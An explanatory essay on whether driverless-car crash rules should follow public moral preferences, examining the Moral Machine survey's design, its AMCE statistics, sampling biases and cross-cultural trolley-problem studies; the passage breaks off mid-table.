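# Public moral preferences as a guide to machine decisions, and whether they should vary by culture

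## The question and the terms it needs

Some decisions that people hand over to machines affect which other people are harmed or helped, and for about a decade researchers have proposed basing those decisions on what the public says is right. The case they have studied most is a driverless car that cannot avoid a crash. Suppose the car is carrying a man, a woman and a boy when its brakes fail just before a crossing, where two elderly men and an elderly woman are walking against the signal. The car can either keep straight on and kill the three pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers. The example comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), in which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported the judgements of more than two million people on such cases.

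### Why someone has to choose beforehand

A human driver in that position hardly chooses at all. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, puts the reaction time in a typical accident at one or two seconds, and notes that a startled driver who swerves into a ditch or oncoming traffic will probably not be prosecuted, because the driver acted without forethought or malice. The people who program a car do not have this excuse, because they have time to think, can consult colleagues, and could have written the software differently. They also cannot rely on the passenger to take back the wheel. Lin reports that distracted people in some simulator experiments needed up to 40 seconds to regain their grasp of the situation.

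The software decides using what engineers call a cost function, which gives each available manoeuvre an expected cost and picks the one with the lowest. Somebody has to enter those costs, and Lin argues that science and engineering do not supply them, because how much worse it is to hit one thing than another is a value judgement. Leaving an entry out doesn't avoid the judgement. Software with no entry for age treats all ages alike, which is itself a moral position, and perhaps the right one.

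One objection is that the software should just brake. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little the car will know and how braking and tyre grip work. Lin had earlier denied that braking is always safest, citing wet roads and tailgaters. If Davnall is right, the crossing poses much less of a dilemma. But braking in a straight line is still a rule that somebody adopts in advance, and the same kind of choice arises in ordinary driving, where no crash is imminent.

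*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes a car in the middle lane with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. Giving one of them more room shifts risk to the other, and over millions of miles those shifts affect who dies. Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 of them cyclists, and two programs would each cut the deaths to 20. Under one program, 15 passengers and five cyclists die; under the other, one passenger and 19 cyclists die. Somebody has to choose a program even if no single journey contains a dilemma. This version of the problem is much harder to dismiss than the one in which a car's brakes fail, though most of the survey evidence concerns brake failure.

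### Three questions

So where should the costs come from? If the answer is "from the public", at least three things need settling:

- Should the public's answers set the rule?
- Should the rule change from one country or culture to another?
- What should happen when the people who own and ride in the cars want a different rule for themselves?

*Public-preference data* are many people's recorded answers to questions about what a machine ought to do. *Calibration to public judgement* means setting a machine's decision rule so that its choices match the ones people say are right. A *utilitarian vehicle* is a driverless car whose software minimises total deaths, even if its passengers die as a result. A *self-protective vehicle* is a driverless car whose software saves its passengers, no matter how much it harms others.

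All three questions appear in the closing lines of *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, which *Science* published in 2016. Their American participants had approved of utilitarian vehicles but preferred self-protective ones for themselves. The paper recommends experiments to learn what standards people expect of driving algorithms. It then concedes that there was no easy way to reconcile moral values with self-interest, let alone across cultures with different attitudes to sacrificing some lives to save others, and adds that public opinion may well shift.

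The questions are connected. Anyone who bases the rule on public answers has to decide whose answers to count, and if countries disagree, following the world average will mean going against what some of them prefer. Car owners are also members of the public, and the same person can give one answer as a citizen and another as a customer. It isn't obvious which answer a carmaker should treat as "what the public wants".

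### The trolley problem, and two ways of judging it

Nearly all this research borrows its scenarios from a puzzle in moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen will die if the tram stays on its track, and one will die if the driver switches to the other. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices would sacrifice one person to save five. According to Foot, we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, but most of us are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

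Foot argued that the cases differ because we owe people two kinds of duty, a *negative* duty not to injure them and a *positive* duty to aid them, and the negative duty is generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, so he should do the least injury possible. The judge would be injuring one person in order to aid others.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) argues that the distinction between killing and letting die is not enough to explain these cases. It replaces the driver with a passer-by standing next to a switch. A passer-by who does nothing lets five people die, while one who throws the switch kills one person. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw it anyway. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to provide organs for five dying patients, although that is also killing one instead of letting five die. Perhaps the difference is that the surgeon uses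 the visitor, whereas the passer-by would save the five even if the man on the side track weren't there. Thomson then imagined that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. She still thought it permissible to turn the trolley, so this explanation also seemed too simple.

These cases involve two styles of moral judgement. In a *utilitarian* judgement, the right act is the one with the best total outcome, which in a crash usually means the fewest deaths. In Lin's example, your car is on a cliff road and meets a school bus that is partly in your lane. Hitting the bus would put 30 people at risk, including you, while driving off the cliff would certainly kill you. If each person's chance of death in the collision is *p*, the expected number of deaths is 30 × *p*, so driving off the cliff is better whenever *p* is above one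 in 30. If *p* is one in three, the expected number of deaths is ten in the collision, compared with one if the car drives off the cliff.

A *duty-based* (deontological) judgement holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they improve the total. Lin also offers cases that favour this kind of judgement. In one, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less expected harm, but it penalises that rider for being careful. In another, the car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Many people would spare the girl, who has more life ahead of her, but the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its members not to discriminate by age.

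Surveys about self-driving cars use cases like those in the trolley problem, but for a different purpose. Foot and Thomson took the verdicts on the simple cases more or less for granted and asked what could explain them, whereas surveys collect people's verdicts and count them. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, call the analogy between cars and trolleys tempting but identify three important ways in which it fails. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the relevance of trolley cases, including against the objection that such crashes will not happen.

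### What people think is right, and what is right

A survey showing that most people think the car should swerve does not establish on its own that it should. A description of what people believe supports a conclusion about what anyone ought to do only if a further premise connects the two. This is the gap between *is* and *ought*, and it also arises in research on rationing medical care. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* notes that racist and sexist policies have sometimes had public support, yet that support seems to do little or nothing to justify them.

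It is easy to move from how people make moral judgements to how machines should act without noticing the gap. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects to an argument by Sütfeld and colleagues that starts from the observation that human moral judgements depend on context and concludes that we have good reason to program cars to follow those judgements. The conclusion could be false even if the observation is true. Connecting them requires a reason to think that people's judgements track what is right, or a reason for machines to defer to people even when people are mistaken. Either reason could be offered, but it would need its own argument.

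Stated preferences often differ from behaviour, and a driving simulator would be a better guide than a questionnaire to how somebody would react in a real emergency. Awad and colleagues accept this but think it irrelevant. A car does not have to copy a frightened driver's reflexes, so they want to know what people think is best when they consider the question calmly.

Whether the gap is as wide as it looks depends partly on what morality is. *Universalism* is the view that a single true morality applies to everyone, whatever they believe. *Moral relativism* is the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the beliefs or practices of some group, such as a society. *Pluralism*, as used here, is the view that several moralities can be adequate, provided each meets certain constraints. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, refers readers to his own essay on these constraints.

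Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, applies this to crash software. A car must kill either a boy crossing against the signal or an adult crossing with it. A universalist must justify killing the boy by something other than popular belief. A relativist of the kind Pölzler considers can justify it by showing that most people in the society believe the car ought to kill the boy, so a well-run national survey would come very close to proving that it ought to. If a neighbouring society believes the opposite, the relativist accepts both answers as correct, while the universalist can accept only one.

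Disagreement between countries does not show that relativism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes the factual claim that societies disagree deeply from the philosophical claim that moral truth or justification is relative, and both from the view that we should tolerate those we disagree with. According to the entry, most philosophers think relativism does not imply tolerance. Pölzler notes that universalists can be tolerant too, since they can think both that another country's cars follow the wrong rule and that it would be wrong to interfere. So a case for local rules need not rest on relativism.

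### Four things to do with the answers

People who argue about "crowdsourcing" the ethics of machines often have different proposals in mind. If a survey found that most people in some country want a car to spare a child over an adult, a government could use that result in at least four ways, which differ greatly in how much they rely on it.

The least demanding way to use a survey of public moral preferences is to treat it as information. Officials read it and then do what they think best, so the data only have to be roughly right. Awad and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They think policy experts should settle ethical trade-offs without a referendum, but should know what citizens prefer so that they can either go along with it or prepare to explain why they didn't. Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine work, told reporters that policymakers need not cater to the public's preferences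 but should expect a reaction if a child gets no special treatment in a crash, according to Valley News.

A government could go further and use the answers to test whether people will accept a rule, which would give the public something like a veto. Awad and colleagues argued in 2018 that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be useless if citizens disliked it and stayed away from driverless cars. The argument is moral as well as commercial, because if the new cars are safer, a rule that keeps people in the old ones will lead to more deaths. But a survey of what people think is *right* is an odd way to test acceptance, which depends on whether they will buy the car, ride in it and put up with it on their street. Bonnefon and colleagues had already found that moral approval and willingness to buy could diverge. In MIT News' *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*,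 Awad left open whether the differences in preferences that the survey found would affect adoption.

Public answers can also break ties. Experts or the law first rule out the options they consider impermissible, and the public chooses among the rest. Awad and colleagues suggest this for cases where policy experts cannot agree. The public's influence then depends on which options are left. If the law forbids any distinction by age, the preference for sparing children has no effect, however many people share it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* would give the public a larger role. It looks for a procedure that combines public intuitions with ethical theory, rather than basing policy on the strongest intuitions or ignoring them.

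The strongest use of public moral preferences makes people's answers the source of the rule, so the car spares the child because most people said it should. The usual defence is that nobody has a better source. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) says that even if we knew the true ethical principles, we would lack the formal specifications a machine needs, and it cites the suggestion that where principles are missing we should apply "an approximation as agreed upon by society". Noothigattu and colleagues turned the idea into a working method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). According to *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (2019), they took the Moral Machine's data, built a model of each voter's moral preferences and averaged the models to get the preference of society as a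 whole. In this use, no official stands between the survey and the car to notice that a question was badly worded or that the respondents were mostly young men, so any flaws in the survey carry over into the car's decisions.

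## The Moral Machine survey and what it measured

The votes that Noothigattu and colleagues averaged came from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues opened in June 2016. Several of its best-known results depend heavily on which dilemmas it showed.

### Thirteen dilemmas at a time

Visitors saw two pictures and had to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car's brakes had failed, and it could stay on course or swerve. Either way, one group of one to five characters would die and another would survive, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. This is a *forced choice*, a question that offers a fixed set of outcomes, usually two, and no way to decline. Visitors who thought the car should treat everybody alike could not give that answer.

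Visitors played in sessions of 13 dilemmas and could stop early or start again. The software built 12 of the dilemmas, two for each feature, around six features of the characters: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. It also randomly chose which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether both groups were pedestrians or one was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing with the signal, against it, or where there was no signal. These nine features allow about 26 million possible dilemmas. The remaining dilemma, which could come at any point in the session, was entirely random, so it could set one child against four executives and a cat.

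The software matched the two groups closely. An age dilemma always had the same number of characters on each side and paired them by sex, so each boy was matched with a man or an elderly man. A number dilemma set a group against the same group with one to four added characters, which could include a dog. In these 12 dilemmas, therefore, no one had to weigh several old lives against one young one. Only the random dilemma could present that choice, which is unfortunate because a programmer filling in a cost function would want to know how people make it.

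Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, or about 17 choices each. After a session, visitors got a summary that compared their choices about whom to spare with everyone else's, and they could share it with friends. From October 2016 the site also offered a questionnaire, in which 492,921 people gave details such as their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion.

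### From clicks to an AMCE

The Moral Machine is a *conjoint experiment*, a survey that varies several features of the options at once and estimates how much each feature affects people's choices. Its results are *average marginal component effects* (AMCEs). A feature's AMCE is how much the probability that people choose an option changes when only that feature changes, averaged over all the other features. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) proposed the measure and applied it to voting and to attitudes towards immigrants.

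For age, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one. The other features vary at random, so the younger group is in the car, or crossing against the signal, about as often as the older group.
2. Turn each dilemma into two records, one for each group. Score a record 1 if the respondent spared that group and 0 if not.
3. Average the scores of the younger groups, and separately those of the older groups. (The team reweighted the records first, because the site had shown dilemmas without a signal more often than the rest.)
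4. Subtract the older groups' average from the younger groups' average.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age is 0.49, which is the share of choices that spared the younger group minus the share that spared the older one. Exactly one group survives in every age dilemma, so the two shares add up to 1, and the younger group's share is (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.745. About 74.5% of choices spared the younger group and 25.5% the older. By the same arithmetic, the AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course means that 53% of choices kept the car on its track and 47% made it swerve.

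These figures are shares of choices, so they don't show how the choices were divided among people. Three-quarters of visitors may always have spared the young, or every visitor may have done so three-quarters of the time. "Young" is also imprecise, because some of the age dilemmas set ordinary adults against elderly people and included no children.

The size of an AMCE depends on the dilemmas as well as on the people. In the main data, a younger group never faced another young group. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas in which the two groups were alike, left them out of the main results, and estimated that giving them equal weight would halve the AMCEs for age, sex, fitness, status and species. A young group facing another young group survives half the time, so the young groups' overall survival rate would be the average of 74.5% and 50%, which is 62.25%. For older groups it would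 be the average of 25.5% and 50%, or 37.75%. The AMCE would fall from 0.49 to 0.245 even though nobody had changed their mind. The AMCE for number of lives would not change, since a larger group can only face a smaller one. The team argued that mixing the two kinds of dilemma would make comparisons between the nine features unfair. That seems right, but it means that 0.49 is not a fixed measure of how strongly people prefer to save the young.

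### The nine preferences

All nine AMCEs are positive when the survey counts them in the direction below, which runs from the strongest preference to the weakest.

| Feature | Whom or what people favoured | Dilemmas behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Equal numbers of each |
| Number | More characters over fewer | The same group with and without extra characters |
| Age | Younger over older | Equal numbers, paired by sex |
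| Law | Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Two groups of pedestrians, one crossing illegally |
| Status | Executives over homeless people | Equal numbers of each |
| Fitness | Fitter over less fit | Equal numbers, paired by sex |
| Sex | Females over males | Equal numbers, such as a female and a male doctor |
| Place | Pedestrians over passengers | Only dilemmas without signals |
| Action | Staying on course over swerving | All dilemmas |

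Awad and colleagues treat the first three as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics policymakers must consider, although Germany's 2017 ethics rules forbid distinctions by age. They do not recommend acting on the preferences for executives or athletes, and they add in the supplement that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

Because the dilemmas were random, the team could also rank individual characters. The four that people spared most were a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat, so a policymaker who adopted the survey's answers unchanged would have to accept sparing a dog over a criminal.

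The character scores again show how much the results depend on who is on the other side. Replacing an adult with a girl raised the chance of survival by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by only 0.16, even though the preference for humans over pets is the strongest of the nine. A lone character in a random dilemma may face up to five others of any kind, so the number of characters on each side presumably often decided the outcome, whoever the lone character was.

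### When the average points against the majority

The AMCE for youth can be positive even if most people would save the older person, other things being equal. Imagine a survey in which the two groups are the same size in half of the dilemmas. In the other half, the younger group is the larger one as often as the older group is. Forty per cent of respondents always spare the young. The other 60% spare the larger group, and when the groups are the same size they spare the old.

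The first group spares the young every time, which contributes 0.4 × 1 = +0.4 to the AMCE. The second group spares the old in all of the equal dilemmas and half of the unequal ones, or three-quarters of the total, and spares the young in the other quarter. The difference is −0.5, which contributes 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3. So the AMCE for youth is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, and 55% of choices spare the young, even though 60% of the respondents favour the old whenever age is the only difference. This happens because age decides all of the minority's choices but only half of the majority's.

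Political scientists found this problem in surveys about candidates. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces an example by Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik with five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters rank the candidates by party first and prefer the man within each party. The other two prefer both women to both men. If the candidates meet in all six possible pairs, the man in each party beats the woman by three votes to two, but the men receive 14 of the 30 votes cast and the women 16. The AMCE for being male is therefore 14/30 − 16/30, or −1/15, even though a majority prefers the man within each party.

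Something like this could have happened in the Moral Machine, but not because of group size, since the groups in an age dilemma are always the same size. The respondents in the invented survey would have spared the young in 40% of the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, giving an AMCE of −0.2, which agrees with the majority. But the signal, the passengers and the swerve still vary in those dilemmas, and any of them could have the effect that group size has in the example.

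For the main age result, though, it is barely possible that a hidden majority favours the old. Suppose that everyone answers the same number of age dilemmas, and that anyone who favours the old when all else is equal spares them in at least half of those dilemmas. Only 25.5% of choices spared the old, so at most 51% of respondents can favour them. For the weakest preference, the same assumptions set almost no limit. Since 47% of choices made the car swerve, up to 94% of respondents could favour swerving when all else is equal. Large AMCEs are therefore fairly safe to read as majority preferences, but small ones are very weak evidence of what most people want.

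According to Imai, the two sides of the dispute in political science agree about what the AMCE is but disagree about whether it is useful for studying elections. Its defenders point out that it measures a feature's average effect on a candidate's vote share, which is what most people who study elections want to know. This defence applies less well to cars. A candidate's vote share depends on many other features at once, so an average over those features has a natural meaning, but a car's rule has to determine what happens in each crash, including one where the two groups differ only in age. Imai also warns against weighting all combinations of features equally without justification. The Moral Machine's estimates give legal and illegal crossing equal weight, although nobody supposes that the two are equally common in crashes.

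### Small differences between people

Awad and colleagues used the questionnaire to check whether the preferences were limited to particular groups. They split respondents into older and younger, male and female, richer and poorer, more and less educated, conservative and progressive, and religious and non-religious. Every group leaned the same way on all nine features. For instance, both men and women spared female characters more often than male ones.

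With all six characteristics in one statistical model, none shifted any preference by as much as 10 percentage points. Men were about six points less likely than women to spare the female characters. (The manuscript prints "0.06 percentage point", but its outcome runs from 0 to 1, so the correct figure must be six points.) Someone one standard deviation more religious than average was about nine points more likely to spare humans over pets and eight points less likely to spare the lawful.

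The team concluded that these variations are theoretically important but not essential for policymakers. That is fair for the strong preferences but premature for the weak ones. Every choice that shifts towards sparing women also shifts away from sparing men, so a six-point gap in the share of choices is a 0.12 gap in the AMCE. This is small compared with 0.49 but twice the preference for staying on course. The results for politics and religion are also somewhat doubtful, because people filled in the questionnaire after judging the dilemmas, and the team concedes in the supplement that the dilemmas could have influenced those answers.

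### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents by giving each a *preference vector*, a list of numbers measuring how much weight a person or group gives to each feature of an outcome. Each country's vector consisted of its nine AMCEs. They rescaled each AMCE to show how many standard deviations the country lay above or below the average country.

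The clustering method began with each country on its own and merged the most similar ones step by step, so that the result was a family tree. It had three main branches:

- The **Western** cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The **Eastern** cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries of the Far East, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
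- The **Southern** cluster contains much of Latin America, and also France and several territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit characters. Western countries leaned more towards letting the car stay on course. All three clusters had a similar weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a similar moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally.

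The Eastern countries had the weakest preference for sparing the young, but they still preferred the young to the old. The published plots put countries' AMCEs for youth at around 0.4 to 0.6, which means that around 70% to 80% of choices spared the younger group. The rescaling gives a disagreement over a weak preference as much weight as one over a strong preference, so two countries can end up far apart because of features that hardly affected anybody's choices.

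The same clusters appeared, with small changes around the French-speaking countries, when the team kept only dilemmas that people had judged from the pictures without opening the written description, so language is unlikely to explain them. The team also split the clustering tree into nine groups and compared these with nine cultural groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which charts countries by their values. About 59% of countries belonged to the largest cultural group in their cluster, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. But about four in ten did not, and the nine clusters put Vietnam and Tunisia with Britain and the United States, and Brazil with Russia and Poland.

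The number three is also somewhat doubtful. The team tried several clustering methods and scored them on two measures of fit. For small numbers of clusters, a different method scored best on each measure, and neither was the one they chose. The tree shows that countries with similar cultures tend to answer alike, but it is much weaker evidence that the world has exactly three moral regions.

### What the country differences go with

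The team then checked whether a country's answers correlated with other facts about it. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings of countries match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Fact about the country | Preference in the survey | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
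| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing females | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from US answers | 0.49 | 72 |

Awad and colleagues suggest explanations for most of these but say they have not established any causes. Individualistic cultures stress the distinct value of each person, which could make the number of lives matter more, and collectivistic cultures stress respect for older members of the community. People who grew up with weak institutions have seen more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, so they may be more forgiving of jaywalkers. The effect is modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rule of law goes with a 3.4-percentage-point increase in sparing the lawful.

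The index of women's health and survival combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which is skewed where parents abort or kill girls. People in nearly all countries favoured female characters, but more strongly where women and girls fare better on this index.

For the last row, the team measured how far each country's nine AMCEs lay from those of the United States, and compared this with differences in answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The correlation was 0.49, which is substantial but leaves a lot unexplained. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance together accounted for about 18% of the variation.

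Some of the measures have their own problems. The individualism scores rest largely on answers from IBM employees around the world. The team also suggests in its supplement that the result on inequality may partly reflect who took the survey. High-status people are over-represented among the respondents, especially in unequal countries, so the preference for executives may partly come from respondents sparing people like themselves.

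### What the pictures left out

Respondents to the Moral Machine know for certain who is in the road and who will die. A real car would have to estimate both. It might put the chance that a small figure is a child at 70%, and the chance that swerving would kill its passenger at one in five. Awad and colleagues admit that their assumptions are technologically unrealistic, but say that they needed them to keep the project tractable. They also left out any relationship between the respondent and the characters, such as a spouse in the passenger seat, because their earlier work had not found that it made much difference.

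They gave a fuller defence in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. A critical article in Mind Matters (2020) quotes them as granting that real cars will have many options besides staying and swerving, but replying that realistic crashes would make it hard to separate the effects of different factors. This is a good defence of the experiment, since psychologists simplify for the same reason and nobody could estimate nine effects from realistic crash reports. It does not help much with calibrating machines to public judgement, because people who would sacrifice an adult to save someone who is certainly a child may not do so for someone who is only probably a child, and the survey does not show how quickly the preference fades as the doubt grows.

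The team did test for several simpler problems. The preferences kept the same direction whether a dilemma came first or thirteenth in a session, whichever side of the screen an outcome was on, and whether people used a phone or a computer. Visitors who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, so some people had probably failed to recognise a few of the characters, which would, if anything, make the published effects too small.

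### Who answered

The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers who came because the site went viral, not a sample drawn to represent a population. Those who filled in the questionnaire were mostly men (about 70%), mostly college-educated and mostly in their twenties and thirties. The standard error on the age result is 0.0008, but it measures only random variation among the people who took part. Adding more participants of the same kind would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias from who stayed away.

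Awad and colleagues reply that representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely hard to recruit, and that testing nine features in each would have been close to impossible. This is true and explains why they used a website, but it does not make the sample more representative. They also suggest that their respondents resemble the tech-savvy people who will adopt driverless cars first. That resemblance would be useful for market research, but these dilemmas are largely about pedestrians, and an 80-year-old on a crossing has a stake in the rule even if she has never heard of the website.

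The Moral Machine team's best evidence that its skewed sample didn't drive the results is a reweighting of the American respondents. The team divided people into 300 types by age, sex, income and education, found respondents for 280 of them, and weighted each type to match its share in a large census survey. The missing types made up less than 4% of the census data. The strongest preferences barely changed and stayed in the same order. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was already the second weakest, changed much. This makes it unlikely that the surplus of young men produced the preference for sparing the young. But the reweighting works only if people who played the game think like people of the same type who didn't, which the team calls a strong assumption.

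They also point to the correlations with culture and institutions, arguing that answers from a worthless sample would be unlikely to correlate with the World Values Survey. These correlations are good evidence that the differences between countries are more than noise, but weaker evidence of how strong a preference is within any one country. If young, educated internet users everywhere put, for example, ten points too much weight on youth, every country's figure would be wrong but the ranking of countries would not change.

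Another problem with the world totals is that each country counts in proportion to its traffic on the website. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied many of the visitors. The team considered weighting all countries equally, which would count Luxembourg as much as India, and weighting by population, which would let a few populous countries dominate. They concluded that all three schemes were defensible and open to criticism, and kept the weighting by traffic. The number of respondents per country ranges from 101 to 448,125, and the team reweighted only the American responses. They note that checking the other 129 countries would mean doing the same for each, with census data that are often difficult to get, and they advise policymakers not to take the survey as the final word on what any society prefers.

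## How far countries differ in other studies

The Moral Machine team sorted countries into three clusters, but its data came from volunteers answering one type of question, in which the car was certain to kill somebody. Other researchers have compared countries using older trolley cases, everyday driving and surveys of attitudes to AI. On the whole, they found that people in different countries share the same preferences but differ in how strongly they hold them. This makes a single worldwide rule easier to defend, though less so than one might expect.

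### Reversals and differences of strength

A preference *reverses* between two countries if most people in one favour an option that most people in the other reject. It varies only in *strength* if both majorities favour the same option but one majority is larger. Suppose a car must hit either a younger or an older person, and 80% of people in one country and 65% in another would spare the younger. A car that follows the local majority would spare the younger person in both countries. If the second figure were 35%, it would spare the younger person in the first country and the older person in the second.

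Differences in how strongly countries hold a preference also matter when two considerations conflict. Software might give each adult's death a weight of 1, take the weight of a child's death from a national survey, and choose the outcome with the lowest total. If a child's death has a weight of 2.5 in one country and 1.5 in another, both countries would save one child over one adult, and more people over fewer of the same age. But if a car has to hit either one child or two adults, the first country's car hits the adults, because 2 is less than 2.5, while the second country's car hits the child, because 1.5 is less than 2.

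A difference in the strength of a preference can also look like a reversal. The Moral Machine's results website rescales each preference from 0.00 for the country where it is weakest to 1.00 for the country where it is strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces some of these scores, including 0.00 for Japan and 0.68 for the United States on sparing the larger group. Japan's score means that its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries ranked, not that people there don't care how many die. On sparing the young, China scores 0.10 and Mexico 0.68. If the original AMCEs ran from 0.4 to 0.6, roughly as the published plots show, these scores correspond to about 0.42 and 0.54. About 71% of choices in China and 77% in Mexico would then have spared the younger group.

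The doctoral dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) also describes the three clusters as differing mainly in the strength of some preferences. Weak preferences are the most likely to reverse, because a small shift can move them past the halfway point. For example, the preference for sparing female characters did not hold in every country.

### The same order in 42 countries

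The best evidence of a worldwide pattern comes from trolley cases without cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people who used the "Classic" mode of the Moral Machine website between June 2017 and March 2019. Each person judged three cases in random order and said what a man in blue should do. The site offered the cases in ten languages, and the team kept only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three. Averaged over countries, the shares who would sacrifice one person to save five were:

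- 81% in Switch, where the man can divert the trolley onto a side track with one person on it
- 72% in Loop, Thomson's variation, where the side track leads back towards the five
- 51% in Footbridge, where the man can push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path

Approval fell in this order in all 42 countries. Many Labs 2, an earlier project with smaller samples, had left some doubt because two of its 19 countries seemed to prefer Loop to Switch. But the typical sample in those two countries was only 39 people per case. If true approval were 81% for Switch and 72% for Loop, samples of that size would put the cases in the wrong order about one time in six, so chance could easily have produced both exceptions.

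The gap between Switch and Loop was also similar in size across countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as big and varied more, even among these countries. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that culture strongly influences how people respond to Footbridge.

Because the average for Footbridge is 51% and countries differ substantially, most people in some countries would almost certainly push, while most people in others would not. So the ranking of the three cases may be universal even though the majority verdict on Footbridge is not. A lawmaker deciding whether to permit an act needs the verdict more than the ranking.

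Comparisons of the United States with China or Japan, which are common in this literature, exaggerate the difference between East and West. Americans were among the Western respondents most willing to sacrifice somebody, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in the East. Asian countries also differed a great deal from one another.

Awad and colleagues explore whether the differences can be explained by *relational mobility*, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Earlier experiments, all in Western countries, had found that people trust somebody less for endorsing the sacrifice. Where relationships last for life, losing that trust is harmful, so people may avoid the view or keep it to themselves. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56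 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The association remained after the team controlled for national income, religiosity and individualism. Among Asian countries, the correlation for Switch was 0.95, although the reported significance level implies that there were only six countries.

If social pressure changes what people believe, a survey still measures their values. But if it changes only what they will admit to, a machine calibrated to the survey will copy people's caution about losing friends rather than their judgement about who should live.

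*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) looked at social pressure more directly, by asking English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act and how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch. Both groups also rated the act's acceptability to others higher than their own likelihood of acting, and this gap was wider among the Chinese. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what other people would think. That seems doubtful, because people who expect others to approve have less reason to hold back.

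Like the main Moral Machine sample, the 42-country sample overrepresents men and young people. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave personal details, 75% were men and 75% were under 32. The participants' youth may have raised the Footbridge figure in particular, since in other research, people born after 1990 accepted such sacrifices more readily than older generations.

### Personal force in 45 countries

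Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested why people object to pushing. Greene and colleagues had argued in 2009 that a sacrifice seems worse when the killer uses physical effort against the victim (*personal force*) and when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. Most of the evidence came from Western countries. Bago and colleagues recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries, who rated sacrifices from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Each person judged one trolley case and one case with the same structure, involving a speedboat and people drowning in the sea.

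The team excluded people who were careless or confused, failed an attention check, or already knew dilemmas like these. These and some smaller exclusions removed 80.6% of the sample from the main analysis, so the team also ran the analysis with the people who already knew such dilemmas included. The table shows how many points lower people rated a sacrifice that required personal force.

| Case and sample | Eastern | Southern | Western |
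|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, all exclusions | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Trolley, with people who knew such dilemmas | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
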